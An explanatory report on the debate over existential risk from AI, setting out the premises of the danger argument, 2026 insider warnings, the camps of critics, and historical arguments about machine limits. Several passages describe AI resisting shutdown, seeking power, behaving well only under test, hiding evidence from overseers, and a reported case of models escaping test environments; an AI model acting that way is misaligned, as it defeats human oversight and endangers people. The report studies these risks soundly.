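# Public fear of dangerous AI and the critics who reject it

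## What do the warnings about AI say, and who rejects them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or scientific reasoning. The best-known systems are chatbots and agents. Agents carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Some people who build these systems, and many who don't, think stronger future versions could cause a catastrophe or even end humanity. Others say this fear is mistaken, exaggerated, self-serving or harmful.

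The largest harm in dispute is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. This would include a future in which people survive but can never again decide anything important. In this report, "the concerned" are those who see a serious chance of an AI catastrophe, and "the critics" are those who reject fear-based accounts of AI, whatever their reason. Some of the concerned think extinction is almost certain, while others put the chance at one in ten. The critics disagree among themselves about nearly everything.

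### The argument in five premises

Most versions of the argument that AI is dangerous come down to this:

1. People will build AI far more capable than themselves.
2. That AI will pursue goals.
3. Its goals may differ from ours.
4. It could then overpower us.
5. We may fail to stop it in time.

*The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a good source for the most confident version of the argument. MIRI is a nonprofit that has studied the subject for two decades.

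The first premise is about what an AI can do, rather than what it will do. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. MIRI expects one because human ability doesn't seem to be a natural stopping point. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. An AI that was good at AI research could also build a better successor, which could in turn build a better one, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. But Go is well suited to machine learning because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. Much of what people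 do lacks such fixed rules and clear results.

MIRI uses "goals" in the second premise to mean outcomes that a system keeps adjusting its behavior to bring about, whether or not it has desires. The chess program Stockfish presumably feels nothing, but it plays to win, and if you block one plan it finds another. MIRI expects a superintelligence to behave like this because long, difficult projects require it, and because customers want AI that can finish such projects.

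Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. The third premise is that this work may fail. Developers create a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts a huge collection of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot tell what the system's goals are by examining those numbers. MIRI compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped pass on genes, including a human taste for sugar and fat, which served people well until they invented junk food. A trained AI might likewise acquire a goal that only approximates what its developers wanted, and the difference might show only once it had new options. MIRI argues that testing is of limited help because a clever system would behave well while it was too weak to take over, so the tests may not show how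 it would act once it had a chance.

The fourth premise depends largely on instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives an agent reason to seek resources and resist shutdown. A machine cannot finish any task once someone has switched it off, and money, computing power and influence would help with nearly all tasks, so the argument does not assume that the machine is malicious. Whether the machine would win is a separate question. MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than we do. It concedes that experiments and shopping trips would not speed up as much as thinking, but expects such a nation to find ways around most of the delays. Much of the case that the machine would win depends on this guess about engineering.

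Those who fear dangerous AI doubt that people will decline to build it or turn it off at the first sign of trouble. A dangerous system would have reason to hide what it could do, and a company that stops voluntarily does nothing to stop its rivals. MIRI is more hopeful about prevention than its reputation suggests. Its essay ends by arguing that governments could prevent the disaster with a worldwide halt and tight control of the hardware. Without an aggressive policy response soon, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90%.

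Many of the people who are concerned are much less sure than that. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) laid out a similar chain so that readers could estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones hold. In his scenario, by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is advanced, makes plans and understands its own strategic position, and there are strong incentives to build it. Safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe ones that look attractive anyway. The unsafe ones seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage, and this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates these steps in plainer terms and lists a precondition that some systems will know what they are and whether they are still in training,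 which could allow them to behave well only when tested.

The chance of catastrophe from such a chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Someone who gives each of five steps 80% ends up at about 33%, and someone who gives each 50% ends up at about 3%. A critic can therefore lower the total by casting doubt on a single step. But the number of steps is partly the writer's choice, and the same opinion can make catastrophe look unlikely or like the default outcome, depending on how the argument is divided. Carlsmith also recast the argument as a short list of ways for things to go well, and noted that one could equally expand it into many more premises.

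The warnings so far describe AI slipping out of human control. People could also stay in control of AI and cause a disaster by using it to do terrible things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives biological and chemical weapons as the usual examples. This doesn't require an AI with bad goals of its own, so a reader can reject the five premises and still worry about misuse.

People worried about AI often summarise their view as a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The highest figure Axios collected was 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gave 10–20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, said only that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some people use "doom" to mean that every human dies, while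 others mean that civilisation collapses or that people lose control of society.

Critics call people who are worried about AI "doomers." The word suggests someone who thinks humanity's end is nearly certain, which describes Yampolskiy and MIRI's leaders fairly well but not Hinton, whose estimates imply that humanity will probably survive.

### How the warning reached a mass audience

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leaders from Meta signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The organisers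 wanted to make this worry easier to voice and to let experts see how many others shared it, according to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement gives no probability, mechanism or remedy, which presumably made it easier to sign.

Three years later, the same worry reached far more people when Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had done AI research for about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly the last four months of it at Anthropic. When he quit, he wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as reprinted from the Associated Press in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He added that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

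Coxon addressed the obvious objection that nobody who believed this would keep building AI. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the stakes, while those at Anthropic understood them and felt trapped in a race, convinced that no one else would act responsibly if they got there first. This repeats the fifth premise, here as an insider's report of what people at the companies think.

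The resignation drew attention because people still at the company agreed with it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him and his colleague Samuel Marks, who said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

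Paul Christiano added his support the next day. He once led alignment at OpenAI and pioneered the technique of training chatbots on human ratings, so AI researchers take his opinion seriously. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that the field could make more algorithmic progress within six months of full automation than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He added that developers train agents to maximize reward, which could teach the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

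*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) counts Christiano among Coxon's backers. That is fair in substance, although Christiano's statement never mentions Coxon. Hubinger's numbers refer to the death of every human, while Christiano's refer to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, after which, he wrote, "most people could die". Christiano also described his figures as subjective beliefs with no precise model behind them.

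By November he sounded more alarmed. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slowed down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This is an estimate of what AI could be capable of, not of how likely it is to attempt a takeover.

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days and eventually passed 150 million. Fortune (2026) compared this with two earlier safety resignations: Jan Leike's from OpenAI in May 2024, with 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, with about 1 million in 48 hours. The argument had barely changed since then, but the circumstances had. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems without permission.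 In July, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, roughly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter urging the US government to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also pointed out that a figure like 10% may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while people outside hear it as they would a 10% chance of an aeroplane crashing.

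The September posts are good evidence of what insiders believe, and insiders see models before the public does. But Coxon offered no measurement that an outsider could check, and Axios, while urging readers to take the warnings seriously, called them "impossible to validate or appraise". The warnings are about future systems and how soon they will arrive, not the chatbots already on sale. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

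### Four groups of critics

The critics are easiest to sort by what they reject.

Some critics think that AI cannot do what the first premise requires, or will not be able to for a long time. The best known is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models. He told Business Insider in September that he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously as risks, but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans. Hollis Robbins (2026) put the doubt more bluntly in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, where she had the novelist Ayn Rand respond to talk of machines smarter than humans by asking "Smarter at what?" and declare that a machine that perceives nothing cannot form concepts.

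Other critics accept, at least for the sake of argument, that AI could become very capable, but deny that it would be dangerous. They dispute the step in the argument where a very capable machine acquires goals that conflict with ours and the means to impose them. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and LeCun both take this position. Shermer (2026) interviewed Pinker in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, and one of the central questions was whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. LeCun, like Marcus, also doubts that language models alone will reach human-level intelligence.

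A third group sees the danger in companies and in present uses of AI. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have argued for years that attention should go to harms people suffer now, such as biased systems and exploited workers, and that businesses cause these harms. Some who share this outlook add that AI companies profit from talk of extinction. Alexander (2026) describes and rejects that charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*.

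Some critics object to the fear itself. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop" that was easy to get caught up in. He also said that the free market, industry collaboration and engagement with government could reduce the harms, which is a reply to the fifth premise. According to the subtitle of Pinker's first public letter on the subject, AI's dangers are real but "doomerism may be counterproductive". A cruder version of this objection spread on X. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) described long threads "exposing" people who warn about AI and accusing them of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston opposes that backlash, and his account reads as partisan.

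The sorting matters because different evidence bears on different critics. If a machine does something Marcus thought impossible, that is evidence against his view but not against Pinker's doubt about the desire for power. Someone who objects to the companies, or to the fear, could accept all five premises without contradiction, because a danger can be real even if talking about it does harm or other harms deserve more attention.

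The longest public exchange between the two sides grew out of the September warnings. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and is one of the concerned, challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had called people like him paranoid. Pinker declined the debate but replied on 26 September in the online magazine Quillette with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Alexander answered on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker responded on 23 November with a much longer piece, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Four days later Robbins, still in Rand's voice, observed that the two men agreed that the machine was dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

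## Does showing that AI is limited show that it is safe?

Marcus and Pinker both doubt that AI will wipe out humanity, but Marcus mostly asks what AI will be able to do, while Pinker mostly asks what a very able AI would do to us. A limits argument is an argument that AI cannot do something, or will not be able to soon. A danger argument is an argument that AI with a certain level of ability is likely to cause grave harm.

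People often respond to warnings about AI by pointing to its limits. For example, they answer the claim that a superintelligence would be hard to control by saying that chatbots still make silly mistakes. Those mistakes are reassuring only if the danger depends on an ability that AI lacks and will continue to lack. People make the opposite error when a model proves a famous theorem and they take this as a sign that catastrophe is near. That follows only if skill at mathematics makes a machine more likely to harm people, which it might if the same skill helps it design a successor.

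Much of the public argument about extinction does seem to be about how limited AI is and how dangerous it is. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI into chains of premises. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Guests on opposite sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, rather than about values or present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive, which is a question about limits, and about whether people could recover from a failure, which is a question about danger. The guests on one podcast are not a representative sample, but they include some of the best-known people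 on each side.

### The same 2% for opposite reasons

A single formula connects the two questions:

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(catastrophe given capability) + P(no capability) × P(catastrophe without it)

P(capability) is the probability that AI gains a particular ability by a particular date. Both must be specified, for example running a laboratory's AI research without human help by 2040. Limits arguments are meant to lower estimates of this probability. P(catastrophe given capability) is the probability of catastrophe if AI gains that ability. Danger arguments are meant to raise estimates of this probability, and critics who think a capable AI would be safe try to lower them.

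If the chance of the capability is 30%, P(no capability) is the remaining 70%. P(catastrophe without it) is the chance that weaker AI causes a catastrophe, perhaps by helping someone make a weapon or by mishandling decisions an army gave it. The formula is the ordinary rule for splitting a probability into two cases, so both critics and people worried about AI can use it.

Suppose two critics, Anna and Ben, each put the chance of catastrophe at 2%. For simplicity, suppose they also agree that weaker AI could not cause a catastrophe, so the last term is zero. Anna thinks the capability will almost certainly not arrive, but that if it did, we would have an even chance of surviving. Ben expects it to arrive and thinks it would very probably not cause a catastrophe.

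Anna: 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02

Ben: 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.02

When the capability arrives, P(capability) becomes 1 for both of them, so Anna must raise her estimate to 50%, while Ben raises his only to 2.5%. They had given the same estimate for opposite reasons, so you couldn't tell from the number alone which of them would become alarmed. For the same reason, it matters exactly what a survey asks. A 2016 survey about when superintelligence would arrive was treated as a survey about whether it was dangerous.

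Evidence about danger would have the opposite effect, leaving Ben more worried than Anna. If a run of accidents convinced Ben that such a machine was ten times as dangerous as he had thought, his estimate would rise from 2% to 20%. The same accidents might raise Anna's estimate of the machine's danger from 50% to 90%, but her overall figure would rise only to 3.6%, because she would still doubt that anyone could build it.

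Anna's jump to 50% assumes that she learns nothing about danger from the machine's arrival itself. She might watch the machine behave well for a year and lower her estimate. She might also reason that, having been so wrong about what AI could do, she should put less trust in her guess about what it would do next. But she cannot keep her 2% estimate by repeating her reasons for thinking the machine was impossible.

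Setting the last term to zero was also a choice, and it favored the limits argument. If Anna thinks weaker AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, she must add 0.96 × 0.01, or about one percentage point, which brings her total to almost 3%. About a third of that risk would come from AI without the ability she doubts. Even if a limits argument convinced her that P(capability) is zero, she would still put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%.

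### Capable or limited, dangerous or harmless

Whether AI is capable and whether it is dangerous are separate questions. People have held all four combinations of answers: that AI is capable and dangerous, capable and harmless, limited and dangerous, or limited and harmless. "Harmless" here means unlikely to cause a catastrophe, since hardly anyone thinks AI does no harm at all.

MIRI and most people worried about AI expect it to be capable and dangerous. LeCun's stated reasons for calm, as Koçak and colleagues describe them, mostly fit the view that AI will be capable and harmless. He expects that an AI trying to manipulate people will have to get past their own AI assistants, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. He also thinks breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Neither reason depends on AI staying weak,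 and the first requires capable AI assistants.

According to the IBM researcher Arthur Samuel (1981), the mathematician Norbert Wiener was complacent about computers in 1952 because he believed they would always be severely limited. In Samuel's account, Wiener thought their parts took up so much more room than the brain's that computers could never match its complexity. His belief that computers were harmless therefore depended on the size of their parts, which engineers might reduce.

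AI can also be both limited and dangerous, a combination that is easy to overlook. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article for Fortune magazine, separated the fear that computers would become superior to people from the fear that people would hand important decisions to computers that could not make them well. The psychologist Ulric Neisser explained the second fear to him. Neisser said that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But a computer pursues only the problem it has, with none of the mixed motives that people bring to a decision. This matters a great deal in a moral or military decision, though not in a technical problem where everyone can tell whether the answer is right.

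Burck also described an article in the journal Science by David L. Johnson and Arthur L. Kobler. In their example, a computer planning a highway can work out a route from the physical facts but miss that the road will be ugly. They worried that the neatness of the answer would tempt people to skip the judgement about values. Burck thought they were extrapolating from very little and assuming that people would always do the stupid thing. He pointed out that a company which left its decisions to a machine would soon lose to smarter competitors. That reply is fair for a business with rivals but weaker for a court or a government agency, because the people affected by its mistakes cannot go elsewhere.

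The same combination of views is common today. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, describe a stereotyped "Ethics" camp that rejects recent excitement about AI as unjustified and also warns about the harm AI is doing now, such as biased decisions about jobs or credit. They call the usual picture of two opposed camps a caricature, and they are right that many people fit neither. Still, it is consistent to expect little of AI and worry about it a lot. If an employer trusts a system that cannot judge applicants well, the applicants suffer because the system is weak, so evidence that AI is limited gives someone with this worry more reason for concern.

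Burck made the reverse mistake of inferring safety from ability. He argued that if computers ever surpassed human brainpower, the fear of leaving decisions to them would become academic, because their judgements would be superior too. But a machine can be better than people at working out how to achieve a goal without sharing their goals. The third premise of the danger argument is that the machine's goals may differ from ours, so Burck assumes the point in dispute.

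### What a missing ability rules out

Showing that AI lacks an ability rules out only the dangers that depend on that ability. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two routes by which AI might lead to extinction. In the first, an AI pursues goals that clash with human interests and escapes control, which typically assumes an AI about as general as a person, or a superintelligence. The second involves accidents and misuse, and can require much less. The paper cites a system designed to find medicines, which researchers easily repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. A proof that nobody will ever build a superintelligence would fully reassure someone who feared only a machine takeover, but it would not address the danger of chemical weapons.

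Even when the feared danger is a machine takeover, critics sometimes argue that AI lacks an ability that the danger doesn't require. One old objection was that machines cannot be properly motivated because they feel no pleasure or pain. Good (1962) replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and added that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. The first reply is enough, because a homing missile is dangerous whether or not it feels anything. Whether machines can feel is a serious question, but answering it would do little to help us predict whether they will seek power.

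If an argument that AI will not gain some ability for thirty years is correct, people have thirty years to prepare, but the argument doesn't show whether AI will be safe after that. Many critics treat the delay as a reason to worry about something else first, and it may be a good one. However, the delay lowers the long-term risk only if people do something useful with it.

### Turing and the argument from dread

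Some of the earliest writing about thinking machines mixes the question of what they can do with the question of whether they are dangerous. Alan Turing, a British mathematician who helped found computer science, asked whether machines could think (Turing, 1950). He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. He then discussed the objections he expected, including one he named "heads in the sand", which is that thinking machines would be so dreadful for us that we should hope they are impossible.

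In the formula's terms, this argument treats a high P(catastrophe given capability) as a reason for a low P(capability). But wishing that a machine were impossible doesn't make it harder to build. One version of the argument is respectable, that people who dread a machine may refuse to build it, but it needs evidence that they are in fact refusing.

Turing thought people seldom put the objection so openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the subject. He suspected it was strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking most and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't think the objection was substantial enough to need refuting and suggested consolation instead. He didn't discuss whether the dread was justified.

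He gave more attention to a group of objections that he called "arguments from various disabilities". People who make these objections grant that machines can do many things but insist that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X included learning from experience, using words properly, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and telling right from wrong. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and each useful for only one narrow purpose. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

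Turing's replies here are entirely about capability, but some items on the list also affect how dangerous a machine would be. A machine that cannot learn from experience is probably easier to manage. But a machine that learns very well from experience and cannot tell right from wrong would be much more frightening than one that can do both. So some of the things AI can't do may be reasons to worry, rather than the evidence of safety a critic would like.

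Another objection came from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing answered that machines surprised him all the time, because he set them going without working out everything that followed from his instructions. He thought it was a fallacy to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Turing was defending the idea that machines might do something new, but ten years later Wiener used much the same point to show that they might do terrible things.

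### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

By 1960, Wiener had given up his earlier calm. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Wiener complained that many people inferred from this that a machine must always remain under its maker's control, and so "pooh-poohed" the danger. They were arguing that machines are safe because they are limited, and Wiener rejected both the belief and the inference.

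He challenged the belief by pointing to programs that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them, using tactics that nobody had foreseen. He challenged the inference by arguing that a machine may escape people's control by being faster than them, even if it is no cleverer. If the operators need longer to understand what a machine is doing than the machine needs to do it, their power to switch it off is of little use. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner might go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before finding out that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

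His other example was nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, because no one would be left to use the results, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and sacrifice the nation.

Wiener wrote about both capability and danger, but he thought machines could be dangerous with very little capability. In the same article he said that the brain was still far better than any machine at the higher levels of logic, and would stay ahead at some level for a long time. The machines he described were dangerous because they were fast and took their instructions literally. He thought that anyone who starts a machine that is too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is what they really want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

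Samuel, whose checkers program was the best known of those Wiener had in mind, published a refutation in Science that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

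Samuel's claim that machines cannot have a will is a limits argument, and it is a reasonable answer to the idea that they might one day rebel. But it doesn't address the bottle factory case. Every intention in that factory came from the person who programmed it, as Samuel said, and the owner still went bankrupt because the program left out something he cared about. Wiener could therefore be right about the danger even if Samuel is right that machines have no will.

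Samuel had a better argument, which Burck reported four years later. He thought people could build more intelligent machines only as they came to understand thinking better, and that this understanding would also give them more control. If that were true, machines would become safer as they became more capable, and a very capable machine would be evidence that its makers understood it. But the argument assumes that nobody can build a mind they don't understand. Developers now train capable systems whose goals they cannot inspect, so capability has grown faster than the understanding Samuel was counting on.

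In 1981 Samuel wrote comments on Wiener's 1952 paper for the mathematician P. R. Masani. Wiener had concluded that computers had no independent will and could threaten people only by embodying "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel declared this conclusion still valid, but he also said that the gap between brain and computer had narrowed greatly, thanks to chips that promised a million circuit elements on a square centimetre. By Samuel's own account, Wiener's complacency had rested on a limit that was disappearing.

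A person can drop a limits argument and still believe, without contradiction, that computers are safe, as long as something else supports the belief. Samuel's other reason was that computers had so far done a great deal of good and that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. That was decent evidence about the computers of 1981, but much weaker evidence about machines that could do far more. In another draft of the same comments, he admitted that the new chips would have greatly increased Wiener's fears.

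### Dreyfus on "can't" and Weizenbaum on "ought not"

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the period's most thorough argument that AI is limited, and it concerns only capability. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) asked how far anyone could program a digital computer to do simple things such as playing games, reading sentences and recognising patterns, leaving aside whether robots could fall in love. He thought that people do these things by keeping much of a situation at the edge of their attention, telling what is essential from what is not, and tolerating ambiguity. A programmer, by contrast, had to spell everything out as facts and rules.

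His book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) borrows an example about a man trying to pick the winner of a horse race. He reads in the newspaper that a jockey's mother died the day before, knows that this jockey takes things hard, and bets on another horse. A computer would store the death among countless other facts about the jockey, such as a second cousin's election as dogcatcher in another city, and would have to check how each was likely to affect the race. A programmer could add a rule for deciding which facts are relevant, but relevance depends on the context, so the computer would need another rule to recognise the context, another to recognise the wider context around that, and so on without end.

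Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four areas. He accepted that computers could handle rote association and simple formal problems such as tic-tac-toe, and could partly handle complex formal problems such as chess. He thought they could not understand ordinary language or solve riddles at all. He concluded that further significant progress was "extremely unlikely", but he was judging the method of the time. In 1965 he left room for progress with "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing model was the brain. In 1972 he said that a machine that learned like a child was beyond the techniques and psychology of the day, though he doubted that it would escape the same problems.

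This argument has no bearing on whether a machine that could do all these things would be safe, but some readers seem to have taken comfort from it anyway. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained about them in a draft reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He sympathised with scholars in the humanities who feared what technology would do to society and to their values. But he called it "cowardice" to meet that fear by hiring philosophers to assure everyone that the computer could go no further. He thought many people praised Dreyfus because they liked the conclusion and didn't care about the reasoning. Papert was furious when he wrote this, and he is not a neutral guide to other people's motives. The behaviour he describes is a more scholarly form of the objection Turing called "heads in the sand".

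Papert also agreed that computers have limits, but noted that people have them too, since neither can draw a round square. Knowing that a more serious limit exists is no use to researchers unless someone can say where it is. For safety, too, a limit is reassuring only if it lies below the level at which the machine becomes dangerous, and a general argument that AI must have a limit doesn't show that the limit is that low.

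Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist also at MIT, thought that asking what computers can do was the wrong place to start. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what people typed into questions. People confided in it even though it understood nothing, and Weizenbaum was appalled that some psychiatrists hoped programs like it could treat patients. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people ought not to give computers certain jobs, such as judge or therapist, even if computers could do them.

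Weizenbaum's argument is therefore about harm to people and to their respect for one another, rather than about extinction. He held that nobody knew how to make a computer wise, so people should not give it work that calls for wisdom. He saw this limit as a reason for restraint, although others found the limits of computers reassuring. He would have objected to a computer acting as a judge even if it reached the same verdicts as a human, because he thought that a person on trial should face someone who shares the human condition. Critics can reply that human judges may be tired or prejudiced, and that turning away a fairer machine would harm people too. A better computer would not settle this dispute, because it is about what people owe one another.

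## Have the claims about what AI cannot do held up?

Dreyfus was writing about programs that people built rule by rule. Critics today mostly write about language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text instead of following hand-written rules. These critics have often said in public what a language model would not manage, so anyone can check whether they were right.

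Most of the specific claims have failed, some within two years. The broader claims behind them have held up better, partly because it is hard to say what would refute them.

### Marcus and the trophies

In January 2020 Marcus tested GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on simple questions. One prompt described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, and left GPT-2 to complete the sentence with the total. It answered five. For four plates with one cookie on each, it answered 24 cookies. Marcus published the results in The Gradient. His article, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, praised the program's fluent prose and its ability to handle typos but concluded that it did not understand what it was saying. GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark Marcus had created.

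Marcus thought the problem went well beyond arithmetic. Understanding a story, he argued, means keeping track of who did what, where and when, and a program can get good at predicting words without doing that. He treated GPT-2 as a test of John Locke's idea that a mind gets nearly everything from experience, and he thought the test had failed despite generous funding. A month later, in *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) proposed a hybrid that would combine learning with stored knowledge and explicit reasoning. Not every critic agreed with his diagnosis. LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, dismissed the counting mistakes as a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network to handle.

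GPT-3 came out a few months later and answered many of these questions correctly, so Marcus and Davis (2020) tried harder ones in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. (Ernest Davis is a computer scientist who often writes with Marcus.) In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the person died. In another, about getting a wide table into the living room, its solution was to saw the door in half. Marcus and Davis said they had designed the questions to be difficult and had thrown out any that a game running on GPT-3 answered sensibly. This method can fairly show that such failures exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

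In June 2022 Alexander put both sets of questions to a newer version of GPT-3. He reported in *My Bet* that it got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 failures right, depending on how strictly he marked, and four and a half of the six GPT-3 failures. He also tried a similar question alongside each original, in case OpenAI had patched the published examples, and found no sign that it had. The following year *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed.

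Marcus correctly identified mistakes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 made, but he was wrong to treat them as symptoms of a fault that later language models would share. The later models were bigger, but OpenAI had also changed how it trained them, for example by using human ratings of their answers, so the results don't show that size alone fixed the problem.

Alexander was careful not to claim a refutation. He pointed out that someone could have fixed ELIZA's habit of answering "hello" with "hello" in the middle of a long conversation, and ELIZA would still have understood nothing. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the point about the models getting better was "true as far as it goes". He also offered to bet that GPT-4 would still fail at physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of his getting access to it. Alexander explained in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI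 Scaling* that he turned the bet down because he expected Marcus to win.

Marcus and Alexander both expected the next model to make silly mistakes, but they disagreed about what the mistakes meant. Marcus saw them as evidence that AI systems lacked a model of the world, which somebody would have to build in. Alexander thought that people don't have a tidy model of the world either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well, and that more training might give a machine equally good habits. The later evidence supports Alexander on this point, because the mistakes became rarer gradually, as you would expect if the systems were getting better at something they could already partly do.

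### What Pinker doubted

Pinker joined the debate the same month with an essay on the blog of Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist about to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. The post, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), also includes Aaronson's reply and Pinker's answer.

Pinker separated the question of whether the human mind works the way GPT-3 does from questions about engineering. He thought it clearly doesn't, since GPT-3 needed the equivalent of about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three. He saw Marcus's questions as experiments testing this hypothesis, so designing new ones after the old ones was not moving the goalposts. This argument has held up very well. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was still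 explaining why AI doesn't "think" or "reason" like humans. But the argument doesn't limit what AI can do, because, as Pinker noted, an aeroplane can outdo a bird while working in a different way.

Pinker did make forecasts on the engineering question of whether enlarging these models is the way to better AI. He doubted that each bigger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before ("Perhaps, though I doubt it"), because astronomical amounts of training text could at best compensate for the lack of a world model. His doubt proved wrong for the blunders that Marcus and Davis had published. Pinker also observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write an article or a legal brief, except as a stunt. Eight months later, in Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), he suggested that perhaps people shouldn't pay an expensive lawyer by the hour for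 a will that a program could generate.

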